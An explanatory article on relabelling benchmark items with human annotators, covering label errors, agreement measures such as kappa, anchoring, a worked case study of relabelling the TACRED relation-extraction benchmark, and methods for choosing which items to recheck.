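# Relabelling benchmark examples with human annotators: showing candidate labels, resolving disagreement and testing the revised labels

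## What it means to relabel a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, such as photographs, sentences or mathematics questions, each with a reference answer called its label. Researchers use it to score and compare AI systems by running each system on every item and counting how often its answer matches the label. Relabelling means asking annotators, the people who assign labels, to decide again what the labels should be for some or all of the items.

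Even benchmarks written by experts can need relabelling. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very hard problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's update, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of them. Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that developers rarely revisit labels after releasing a benchmark, and that later benchmarks often copy those labels along with their mistakes.

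### How labels are first collected

Annotators can choose a label from a list, or they can confirm or reject a label that someone else has proposed. Confirming a label is a weaker check than choosing one, but it makes very large benchmarks practical because an untrained worker cannot remember a thousand categories.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009, shows why. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how its creators entered each category's name into search engines and used that name as the proposed label for the pictures they found. Crowd workers then saw a description of the category and a grid of pictures, and selected every picture that contained such an object. A picture entered the collection if a large enough majority selected it. The workers never saw the other categories, so they could not know how fine a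 distinction the benchmark required. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who sees one breed under the name of another has little reason to object. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated the confirmation task with many proposed labels per picture, their annotators often accepted several labels that could not all be true of the same object, which suggests that the original search had in effect determined the label in those cases.

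Annotators can miss wrong labels even when they are looking for them. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), one annotator judged whether the labels on a set of images were correct, wrong or unclear. On test images whose true labels the researchers knew, the annotator accepted 29% of the wrong labels and rejected none of the correct ones. This is only one person's result, but an annotator asked to approve a label they have been shown would be expected to err towards accepting it.

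Other labels come from a model, or from a specialist who writes them from scratch. In programming benchmarks, a set of automatic tests often takes the place of a label, and a solution counts as correct if it passes them.

### What a wrong label does to a score

When a benchmark's reference label is wrong, a model can lose the point for a correct answer. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two benchmarks that ask models to translate English sentences into first-order logic. In FOLIO, 117 of the 275 items they reviewed had an incorrect reference formula. Gemma 4 31B scored 50.9% against the original formulas and 74.2% against the corrected ones, though part of that gain may have come from the corrected list of symbols the model was also given. Two other models gained 11 and 13 percentage points on the same items.

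A wrong label can also cause a wrong answer to be scored as correct. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, and scored the same models again. On one of the three subsets, the number of false positives, where a model reports an object that is not there, almost doubled for most models. The additional false positives had been scored as correct before because the original labels were also wrongly "yes". On another subset, false positives fell, most likely because more of the original "no" labels there were wrong and models had lost points for correctly reporting objects.

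The two effects can together make the worse model score higher. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 50 have wrong labels. A model that answers every item correctly matches only the 950 correct labels, so it scores 95%. A weaker model answers 930 of those 950 correctly and matches the wrong label on 40 of the other 50, so it scores 97%. With corrected labels, the first model would score 100% and the weaker one at most 94%.

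Models repeat wrong labels when they have learned from data with the same systematic mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, with about 6% wrong in ImageNet's validation set. The larger image models of that time reproduced the wrong labels more often than the smaller ones. The paper defines original accuracy as the share of answers that match the published labels, and corrected accuracy as the share that match after people have repaired the wrong labels and removed the items they could not repair.

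### Three kinds of disputed item

When a model's answer differs from the label, or two annotators disagree, the model or one of the annotators may be mistaken. If not, the item is faulty, and what a relabeller should do depends on the kind of fault.

A label error is a label that is wrong under the benchmark's own guidelines, and the remedy is to replace it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of school arithmetic problems. Someone has 28 cookies, split equally among 14 bags, and 86 candies, and the question is how many bags of cookies there are. The correct answer is 14, but the answer key had 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag.

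A label may be right but incomplete. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a desk labelled "computer mouse". The photograph does contain a mouse, but it also contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet categories, including a keyboard, a monitor and a printer, and a model that answers "printer" gets no credit. The remedy is to add labels for the other objects. Tsipras and colleagues found that models scored about ten points lower on pictures with several objects than on ImageNet as a whole. The gap between these pictures and those with one object almost vanished when any object in the picture counted as a correct answer.

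Tests for computer programs can be incomplete in the same way. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to audit 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tests in 35.5% of those tasks required details of one particular solution. The tests for one task required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so many working repairs failed.

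A benchmark question may have no single answer. Sometimes it has none. Vendrow and colleagues cite a question about whether a baby has socks on, where the picture gives no way to tell, and a word problem that begins with ten cow stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". They removed such questions because no new label could repair them. Other questions have several defensible answers. ImageNet, for example, has separate categories for laptops and notebook computers, though most people now use the two words for the same thing. Disagreement that remains because more than one answer is defensible is called label variation. If a relabeller forces a single label onto such an item, the new label is still arbitrary.

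An item can be both incorrect and ambiguous. Of the 49 FOLIO items that Brunello and colleagues judged ambiguous, 37 also had an incorrect formula, and correcting it would still leave them without a single right answer. People can also differ on whether a label is an error or a valid alternative. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of sentences, and annotators decide whether the first shows the second to be true (entailment), shows it to be false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In one pair, the first sentence stated that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second stated that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives only the lowest price, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

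At least a month later, the same four annotators read all the labels, with the reasons for each, and judged whether each reason made sense. The annotator who had chosen contradiction now rejected it, while two of the other three found the reasoning sound. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error when nobody who gave it still stands by it, so contradiction became an error. If they had gone by the majority of the other annotators, it would have stayed as a legitimate second answer.

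### The steps of a relabelling

Projects differ a good deal in detail, but the work falls into six steps.

1. Choose the items. Few teams can afford to have people reread a large benchmark, so they usually look for suspicious items first. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* concerns a benchmark in which a system must pick the dictionary meaning that a word has in its sentence. For that project (2026), a panel of models ranked 4,917 items by how strongly the models' answers contradicted the label, and only the most disputed went to human experts. Researchers can also mix in control items, which nobody suspects of error, to measure how often relabelling changes a label that had no apparent fault.

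2. Show the candidates. A candidate label is any label that the annotator sees as a possible answer. Northcutt and colleagues showed each worker two, the original label and the one that an algorithm thought more likely, with example pictures of both. The opposite choice is blind annotation, in which annotators see neither the original label nor any model's answer.

3. Collect the answers. Several people normally label the same item without consulting each other. In the study by Northcutt and colleagues five workers judged each flagged item, and each could answer that it showed the original label, the alternative, both or neither.

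4. Resolve disagreement. A voting rule can settle the matter. Northcutt and colleagues counted an original label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers saw it in the item, and put the item in a category of its own if no majority agreed on anything else. The alternative is adjudication, a further decision by another person or by discussion. The two reviewers of FOLIO disagreed about whether the original formula was correct in 9.1% of items, and talked each case through until they agreed.

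5. Audit the result. Relabelling makes mistakes too, and a check by some other route can catch them. FOLIO also has a label for whether a conclusion follows from a short story, so Brunello and colleagues ran an automatic theorem prover on their corrected formulas to see whether it reached the same verdict as their corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues looked through their own corrections and found some that were wrong even though all five workers had agreed on them.

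6. Rescore the systems. Researchers compare the systems' answers with the revised labels and see which scores moved and by how much.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were correct but held back updated scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. The new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. By then, the share of problems found to have errors had risen to 42%, so a team that had simply accepted the May flags would have missed some errors.

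Setting the rule for disputed items before seeing the new scores also protects the result, because a team that sets it afterwards can favour one system without meaning to. In the word-meaning project, the researchers set the rule before the experts began work, and the models' votes did not count towards the final label.

### Measuring agreement: kappa

When two annotators label the same items, the simplest measure of consistency is the share of items on which they agree. That figure flatters them, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

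kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the annotators' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

Two annotators might answer 100 yes/no items and agree on 90, with each saying yes 80% of the time. If their answers were independent, both would say yes on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the items and both would say no on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. If each had said yes half the time, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90 matches would have given a kappa of 0.80.

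The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describes a case in which 95% of the items belong to one of two categories. Annotators would then agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so two who agree on 90% have done slightly worse than chance. The worked example uses the version of kappa that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, which estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. Related measures pool these frequencies across annotators, or allow for more than two annotators and for several labels per item. Values from different measures are not interchangeable, so an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it.

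None of these measures shows that a label is true. Agreement is evidence that annotators understand the instructions in the same way, but Artstein and Poesio stress that people can share a prejudice and all be wrong. ImageNet included a picture only if a convincing majority of workers voted for it, yet Kisel and colleagues report that the "canoe" category in its validation set contains only kayaks.

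### Anchoring

Annotators can also agree because they have all seen the same suggested label. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave the name anchoring to people's tendency to adjust too little from an initial value. In relabelling, anchoring refers to the influence of a label an annotator has already seen on the label they then give.

In the original demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Annotators usually choose a category rather than estimate a number, and the labels suggested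 to them are often correct, whereas the wheel's number was arbitrary. Experiments on labelling itself are therefore needed to find out how strongly anchoring affects annotators.

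## A complete example: relabelling the TACRED test set

In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) relabelled part of TACRED, then one of the most widely used benchmarks for extracting facts from text. They reported figures for nearly every step, so readers can check how much the result supports. A year later another team relabelled the whole benchmark by a different method, and comparing the two reveals errors that Alt and colleagues were unlikely to find.

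### The task and the original labels

TACRED tests relation extraction, in which a system reads a sentence with two marked phrases and names the relation between them. One of its sentences mentions "Irene Morgan Kirkaldy, who was born and reared in Baltimore". With her name and "Baltimore" marked, the label is `per:city_of_birth`. TACRED has 41 such relations, all concerning people or organisations, and uses the label `no_relation` when the sentence expresses none of them for the marked pair. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (2017). It has 106,264 items, 79.5% of them labelled `no_relation`. Researchers train models on about two thirds of the items, tune them on a development set, and score them on a test set of 15,509.

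Each marked phrase also has a type, such as person, city or job title, which limits the possible relations. According to the paper's supplement, *TACRED Data Collection and Validation*, crowd workers saw the sentence with both phrases highlighted and chose from the relations that fitted the two types, or answered that none applied. For about one item in eleven, annotators in an earlier evaluation had already approved the relation, and the crowd workers only had to find the sentence and the phrases that expressed it.

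The original team did check its labels. One author examined 300 items and judged 93.3% of them correct. Five workers also labelled the same 761 pairs of phrases. All five agreed on 74.2% of the pairs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54. The reported figures imply that any two workers agreed on roughly 87% of the pairs. They would have agreed on about 72% by chance, because most pairs had no relation, and (0.87 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) is about 0.54.

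### Selecting 2,350 items

By 2020 the best models still failed on almost 30% of TACRED by the usual measure, and Alt and colleagues wanted to know how much of this error came from wrong labels. Paying trained annotators to reread the whole benchmark would have cost too much, so they ran 49 models on the development and test sets and counted, for each item, how many predicted a different label from the original.

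They then formed two groups. The challenging group contained every item that at least half of the models got wrong, which was 1,923 items in the test set. The control group contained up to 20 random items for each label, including `no_relation`, from those that at least 39 models got right. Many relations had fewer than 20 such items, so the test set had 427 controls. Together the groups made up 15.2% of the test set.

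Items that between 11 and 24 models got wrong belonged to neither group, so nobody rechecked them. The 49 models were variants of only a few network designs, all trained on TACRED's own labels, so most of them could learn a mistake that was common in those labels. A test item with such a mistake would look easy, and annotators would see it only if it happened to be drawn as a control. The team's code release, DFKI-NLP's *TACRED Revisited*, includes the predictions of all the models, so anyone can try a different threshold.

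### The menu and the third annotator

The annotators had studied linguistics, had long experience of similar work, and practised on 500 sentences before they began. For each item, they saw the sentence with its two phrases highlighted and a menu of candidate labels. The menu included the original label, every label any of the models had predicted, all other relations that fitted the types of the two phrases, and `no_relation`. It listed the relations alphabetically, with `no_relation` at the end, and did not show where each label had come from.

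An annotator could choose `no_relation`, one relation, or two relations, but only if the sentence expressed both. For example, one sentence describes a man named Gross as a native of Potomac, and the annotators labelled it with both city of birth and city of residence. When two annotators disagreed, a third decided and could consult the original label.

### What changed

In the test set, the annotators revised 960 (49.9%) of the challenging items and 38 (8.9%) of the controls. The rates for the development set were similar, at 52.1% and 8.1%. Only 3.1% of the re-examined test items received two labels.

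About half of all revisions replaced a relation with `no_relation`. For instance, the crowd had labelled Havana as a man's city of residence because the police arrested him at its airport. Another 36% replaced `no_relation` with a relation. The crowd had missed the family relation in a sentence that describes Benjamin Chertoff as the cousin of Michael Chertoff. The remaining 15% exchanged one relation for another or added a second.

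The two annotators' agreement with each other was high, with a kappa of 0.87 on the test items. The crowd workers' kappa was only 0.54, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the crowd's sample was selected differently and `no_relation` was more common in it. Still, the annotators were consistent on items that Alt and colleagues had chosen for their difficulty. They agreed much less with the original labels, with a kappa of 0.55 overall and 0.44 on the challenging items.

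Alt and colleagues then rescored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of a model's reported relations that match the labels, and recall is the share of the labelled relations that the model finds. A correct `no_relation` prediction doesn't count towards either measure, so F1 depends mostly on the fifth or so of the items that have a relation.

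The mean F1 of the 49 models rose from 62.1 to 70.1. The revisions affected 998 items, 6.4% of the test set, but were concentrated in the part that counts towards the score. Three newer models that had not been used to select the items each gained between 7 and 8 points. Their order did not change. KnowBERT, the best of them, rose from 71.5 to 79.3 and stayed just ahead of SpanBERT.

Some of the rise in scores comes from the choice of examples. The annotators mostly reviewed examples that models had got wrong, so they had many chances to raise scores and few to lower them.

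### Whether the menu influenced the annotators

A long list of candidate labels weakens the influence of any one suggestion. The list always included the original label, but the annotators could not tell which one it was. Most of the models' predictions would have been listed anyway because they fitted the entity types. A prediction that did not fit could have stood out, but the annotators still could not see how many models had made it.

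The annotators also often rejected the models' predictions. Alt and colleagues found that the models' most common prediction differed from the revised label for 1,017 of the 2,350 items. In 646 of these, the models had predicted `no_relation` although the sentence stated a relation. In another 96, the prediction relied on an inference that the guidelines rule out, such as counting a charity's spokesperson as one of its top members.

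Most of these 1,017 cases are probably items whose original label the annotators had kept. The challenging group had 963 such items, and at least half of the models had answered each of them differently from the original label. So when the annotators did change a label, they usually seem to have chosen the models' most common answer. The more likely explanation is that the models had found real errors. Anchoring could also produce this pattern in principle, but it is hard to see how when the labels were unmarked and in alphabetical order. A firmer answer would need a second group of annotators to label the same items from a menu built without the models' predictions.

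A short list of candidate labels gives less protection. For a person and a job title, `per:title` is the only relation that fits, so the annotator could only accept or reject it unless a model had predicted another relation. This is close to the confirmation task that ImageNet's workers performed.

The original label was most likely to influence the outcome when the third annotator settled a disagreement. Kappa is never higher than the share of items on which two annotators agree, so a kappa of 0.87 means they agreed on at least 87%, and the third annotator probably decided no more than about 300 of the 2,350 items. On those items, however, the third annotator could treat the original label as evidence that it was correct. If this had any effect, it most likely preserved some original labels that a third annotator working blind would have changed, which would make 49.9% slightly too low.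 Showing the third annotator only the two conflicting answers would have avoided the problem.

### What the control group can show

Because of the control group's make-up, its revision rate of 8.9% cannot be applied to the 13,159 test items that nobody re-examined. Doing so would predict about 1,170 further revisions.

| Original label | Controls | Controls revised | Items not re-examined |
|---|---|---|---|
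| A relation | 407 | 38 (9.3%) | 1,585 |
| `no_relation` | 20 | 0 | 11,574 |
| All | 427 | 38 (8.9%) | 13,159 |

Alt and colleagues sampled up to 20 controls for every label, and 41 of the 42 labels are relations. As a result, items with a relation make up 95% of the controls but only 12% of the items that nobody re-examined. The 8.9% is therefore almost entirely a rate for items with a relation, and an estimate for the rest of the test set has to treat items with and without a relation separately.

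For items with a relation, 9.3% of 1,585 gives about 150 further revisions. Even this estimate is rough, because a relation with few items in the test set could supply as many controls as a very common one.

For `no_relation`, the annotators revised none of the 20 controls, but 20 items are too few to show that the error rate is low. Suppose that a share p of the easy `no_relation` items have labels that the annotators would change. The probability that 20 random items include none of them is (1 − p)^20. This falls to 5% when

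p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So at the 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with any error rate up to about 14%. If 14% of the 11,574 remaining `no_relation` labels were wrong, the annotators would have about 1,600 more labels to change, more than all the revisions they made. The true rate may well be close to zero, but the control group is too small to rule out 14%. With 300 controls and no revisions, the upper limit would have been 1%.

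The limit also applies only to items that at least 39 models got right. The controls included none of the items that 11 to 24 models got wrong, where errors are presumably more common.

A revision does not always correct an error, either. Kappa between the revised and original labels was 0.96 on the test controls. If all 38 revisions had counted as disagreements, the labels would have matched on only 91% of the controls, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.91. At least half of the 38 must therefore have counted as agreements. In those cases the annotators presumably kept the original label and added a second, so the original was incomplete rather than wrong.

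### Relabelling the whole benchmark

Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) objected in *Re-TACRED* that Alt and colleagues had examined a small and biased sample. Most of the test set was still uncorrected, so when a model's prediction differed from a label there, nobody could tell which was wrong. Stoica and colleagues therefore had crowd workers relabel the full training, development and test sets.

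They also found a fault in the menus. In a random sample of 1,000 items, about 5% had the wrong type for at least one of the marked phrases. "Thomas More Law Center", for example, had the type "person". An annotator who sees only relations that fit a person cannot choose the right relation for a law centre. The menu Alt and colleagues used had the same weakness, except where a model happened to predict a relation that didn't fit the given types. Alt and colleagues had found such items in their error analysis, including one in which the word "independent", describing a journalist, had the type "religion".

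Stoica and colleagues gave workers an extra option, `WRONG_TYPE`. They also widened the menus by merging the 27 possible pairs of types into eight groups of easily confused pairs, such as a person with any kind of place, and letting workers choose from all the relations in a group. Some groups had up to 14 relations, which the researchers thought too many to compare reliably, so they split the longer lists into menus of at most nine. If a worker found nothing suitable in one menu, the item came back with the next.

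Since they relied on crowd workers, they needed strict checks:

- Workers needed at least 500 approved tasks on the crowdsourcing platform and an approval rate of 95%.
- They had to answer every question correctly in a test on the relations they were going to use.
- One sentence in every five had a known answer, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 80% of these right.

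The last check removed about 10% of the workers. It was needed because some people did the entry test carefully and then answered at random. These sentences tested the workers, whereas Alt and colleagues' control items tested the original labels.

Two workers labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, a third labelled it too, followed by more workers if the disagreement continued. Nobody could settle a disagreement by consulting the original label. At 15 cents for five sentences, the first round would have cost about $8,000, so the researchers could afford to relabel everything once they gave up on using linguists.

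Kappa was 0.77, compared with 0.54 for the original labels. Better workers, a wider choice of labels and simpler questions probably all helped. The questions were simpler because Stoica and colleagues had rewritten the definitions that caused the most confusion. They merged the relation between a company and its parent with the relation between a member and the body it belongs to, since a single sentence often does not show which applies. They widened the definition of an organisation's "headquarters" to include any branch or office. They also took the word "native" to indicate only a place of birth, so the sentence about Potomac, which Alt and colleagues had given two labels, received one.

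### How much was error

The new labels differed from the old ones in 23.9% of the sentences. Stoica and colleagues call all of these old labels incorrect, but a label that was right under the old definition is not an error, even if it is wrong under the new one. Three quarters of the changes turned `no_relation` into a relation. That is more than a fifth of all the `no_relation` labels, well above the 14% limit implied by Alt and colleagues' controls, but many of these changes result from the new definitions.

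The largest effect probably came from sentences such as "Holly showed off her jewelry", with "Holly" and "her" as the marked phrases. The old guidelines were unclear about whether two references to the same person counted as a relation. The new guidelines gave such pairs a separate label, `per:identity`. These sentences make up nearly 10% of TACRED, and almost all of them must have been labelled `no_relation` before, because the only other label that the crowd commonly gave them, `per:other_family`, appears only a few hundred times in the benchmark. The new label could therefore explain about half of the changes from `no_relation` to a relation.

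Stoica and colleagues also removed 1,058 sentences that were not in English. After studying the sentences that caused the most disagreement, they removed almost 14,000 more, about 13% of the remainder. Many of these had a badly marked phrase, such as "Champions" in "Champions League". Removing disputed sentences makes a benchmark easier as well as cleaner. *Re-TACRED: A New Relation Extraction Dataset* (2020), an earlier workshop version, reports results from before the second removal. The three models that the team tested scored 1.1 to 1.5 points lower there than in the final version. Kappa was already 0.77 in the workshop version, so the second removal does not explain the higher agreement.

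The final scores rose by 14.3 points on average, much more than the 8 points that Alt and colleagues had found. This rise includes the effects of revised training labels and new relation definitions as well as the revised test set. Another experiment by Stoica and colleagues separates some of these effects by using only the relations whose definitions had stayed the same, training the models on the old labels, and changing only the test set.

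| Model | F1, all relations, old labels | F1, all relations, new labels for training and test | F1, unchanged definitions, old test labels | F1, unchanged definitions, new test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-LSTM | 66.2 | 79.4 | 72.3 | 74.8 |
| C-GCN | 66.3 | 80.3 | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| SpanBERT | 69.7 | 85.3 | 75.0 | 78.9 |

When the definitions and training were unchanged, scores were only 2 to 4 points higher on the new test set. In the workshop version, which still contained the disputed sentences, the gain was 0.6 to 1.8 points. Most of the 14.3 points therefore came from new definitions and better training data, and only a small part came from correcting the test labels.

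The comparison between models changed too. The networks PA-LSTM (2017) and C-GCN (2018) were level on the old benchmark. On the new one, C-GCN was about a point ahead overall and led in every category of relation that the researchers examined, including relations between two people, where it had been 10 points behind.

Precision and recall both rose after the revisions by Alt and colleagues. One of their simpler networks, for example, went from 67.2 to 72.5 in precision and from 53.5 to 61.4 in recall. In the experiment with unchanged definitions, precision rose by 8 to 10 points but recall fell by 1.6 to 3.7 points. Recall falls when the labels contain more relations that the models miss. These relations most likely come from sentences where the crowd had overlooked them too. The models agreed with the original label on such sentences, so Alt and colleagues could have found them only among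 their 20 `no_relation` controls.

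## Choosing which items to send back to annotators

Annotators can correct only the labels they are shown, so Alt and colleagues had little chance of finding the mistakes in TACRED that their models repeated. Methods of choosing items can be judged by how many items people must read for each error they find, and by which types of error they miss, since most methods tend to miss at least one.

### Everything, or a random sample

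Relabelling a whole benchmark means checking every item, and the cost depends mainly on who checks them. Northcutt and colleagues paid crowd workers $7.20 an hour and allowed five seconds per judgement, or about one cent. At that rate, five judgements on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would cost about $2,500. The experts who reviewed a sample for the same study took 67 seconds per picture, so two experts would need a total of almost 1,900 hours to each review the full set. For QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles, even five crowd judgements per doodle would cost about $2.5 million.

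Full relabelling also puts every correct label at risk of being changed by mistake. If 11% of ImageNet's labels are wrong and annotators wrongly change 2% of the correct ones, they add almost 900 errors.

A random sample is better for measuring a benchmark's quality than for repairing it. It is cheap to relabel and gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. With 300 pictures and a true rate of 11%, the estimate would usually fall within 4 percentage points of the truth. But the annotators would find only about 33 errors, and labels outside the sample would stay unchanged.

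### Items that many models get wrong

If most models disagree with a label, the label may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models handle statistics exams, applied this rule to 73 multiple-choice questions. The researchers checked every question on which at most one model matched the answer key, and found two errors in the key, both in a high-school exam. The other questions they checked were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question. This check would have missed any wrong answer in the key that two or more models also gave.

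*Hard or Mislabeled?*, which Haolin Guo published in November 2026, measures how well one can find wrong labels by selecting the items that a chosen set of models gets wrong. Guo calls this a failure screen. ImageNet's validation set is good for testing it because people have relabelled the whole set. Guo relied mainly on ReImageNet, a 2026 project whose annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and counted a label as wrong if no box contained an object of that category. By this standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. All 66 classifiers in Guo's main group failed on 1,892 pictures. ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those had a wrong label.

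| Pictures sent back | Number | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures with a decision | 48,912 | 5,410 (11%) | 100% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 11,518 | about 3,180 (28%) | 59% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 1,833 | about 1,120 (61%) | 21% |
| A random sample of the same size | 1,833 | about 200 (11%) | 4% |

Stricter screens collect more label errors because a correctly labelled picture drops out as soon as one model recognises the object. A wrongly labelled picture drops out only if a model gives the same wrong answer as the label. Going from one ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to all 66 models removes 91% of the correctly labelled pictures but only 65% of the wrongly labelled ones. In general,

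share of wrong labels after screening = overall share of wrong labels × (share of wrongly labelled items that survive / share of all items that survive)

For the strictest screen this is 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375, or about 0.61.

As the last column of the table shows, screening misses many wrong labels. With the strictest screen, annotators review fewer than two pictures per error found, but they never see almost four fifths of the wrong labels. Even rechecking every picture where a single ResNet-50 disagreed with the label would miss 41% of the wrong labels, because on those pictures the model gave the same wrong answer as the label.

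The yield also depends on the model. Wrong labels account for 18% of the apparent mistakes of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, and 42% of those of the most accurate model in the group. As models improve, a larger share of their disagreements with the labels is worth sending to annotators.

### Where Guo's curve fails

Guo fitted a curve that predicts the share of wrong labels from the share of pictures that remain after screening. Each time the number of remaining pictures halves, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4. For screens built from two other model families, the curve was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

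The curve's prediction was far too high for the kind of screen used to build ImageNet-A, a benchmark of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. That screen let the model choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. When Guo applied a similar rule to the validation set, the curve predicted that 60% of the selected pictures would have wrong labels, and the true figure was 24%. With fewer categories to confuse, the model fails less often, so few pictures are selected and the screen looks strict. But the restriction removes correctly and wrongly labelled pictures at about the same rate, so it does not raise the share of wrong labels. When Guo allowed all 1,000 categories, the prediction came within 4 percentage points of the true figure.

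The curve was too low for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories with only 0.8% wrong labels. Good classifiers make very few real mistakes on it, so label errors make up about half of the pictures left after the strictest screens, in one case 7 out of 13. The curve was also too low for ImageNet-V2, a later set of 10,000 pictures collected by ImageNet's method. It predicted that 46% of the pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong would be mislabelled, but 67% were. A team with a new benchmark should therefore have people check a sample of the pictures left after screening before relying on any predicted rate.

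### Telling hard items from wrong ones

A plain count of failures mixes wrong labels with hard items. Land and Bikel separate them by taking the models' strength into account. On a hard item with a correct label, stronger models match the label more often than weaker ones. On an item with a wrong label, they match it less often. The method describes each item by a curve:

P(match) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

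The ceiling is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the label. For each item, the method fits the curve with a ceiling of 1 and again with a ceiling of 0, and flags the item if the curve with a ceiling of 0 fits the models' answers better.

Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels. Ranking items by the number of models that disagreed with the label gave 73.5%, and counting only the ten strongest models gave 91.5%, so most of the improvement comes from relying on strong models. GPT-5.4 judged which labels were wrong by combining several models' judgements, so these percentages may be too high if those models share mistakes with the 114.

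Collecting 2.4 million answers would be expensive, but the method needs only a record of which items each model got right, and many benchmark teams already have one. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 items on which every text-generating model gave the same answer, mostly the answer in the key, so an error that all of them repeated would go undetected. Some models repeat errors far more than others. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score answers, agreed with 78% of the labels that the method had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on those labels or on data derived from them.

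### Ranking by confidence

A team with only one model can use the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed a widely used method of this kind in *Confident Learning*, and Northcutt and colleagues later applied a version of it to test sets.

1. Obtain the probability of every label for every item, from a model that did not train on that item. One way is to split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the rest. Otherwise the model may simply have memorised the labels.
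2. For each label, take all the items that carry it and average the probability that the model gives it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. For each item, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, keep the most probable. If there are none, leave the item out of the count.
4. Enter the counts in a table with a row for each label in the benchmark and a column for each label found in step 3. Items whose row and column differ are probable errors.
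5. Scale each row up to the full number of items that carry its label. The share of items whose row and column differ is now an estimate of the error rate.
6. Rank all items by the probability of their benchmark label minus the highest probability of any other label. Send the lowest-ranked items to annotators, as many as the estimated number of errors.

The thresholds correct for a model that gives higher probabilities to some labels than to others. Suppose the average is 0.9 for "leopard" and 0.6 for "jaguar". A picture labelled "leopard" that gets 0.35 for leopard and 0.65 for jaguar counts as a probable jaguar. A picture labelled "jaguar" that gets 0.3 for jaguar and 0.7 for leopard counts as neither, because both probabilities are below their thresholds, even though the model's top answer is leopard. If 600 of 1,000 pictures labelled "leopard" reach a threshold, 60 of them as jaguars,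 step 5 scales the 60 up to an estimated 100 jaguars among the 1,000.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the object's true class. Leopards may be mislabelled as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but the method assumes this chance is the same for every leopard picture. In practice, unusual pictures confuse both models and people. For example, the method flagged a correct "airplane" label because the picture showed the view from the cockpit.

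Northcutt and colleagues spent $1,623 on crowd workers for ten datasets, and the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors on average. Experts reviewed about one flagged and one unflagged picture from each ImageNet category to see what the method had missed. They found a problem with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. The method had left 89% of the pictures unflagged, so the team raised its estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to about 20%.

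In more than half of the problems in unflagged pictures, the original label was right but a second label also applied. If only labels the experts rejected outright count as errors, the rates are 28% and 7%. Even then, about two thirds of the errors were in pictures the method had not flagged.

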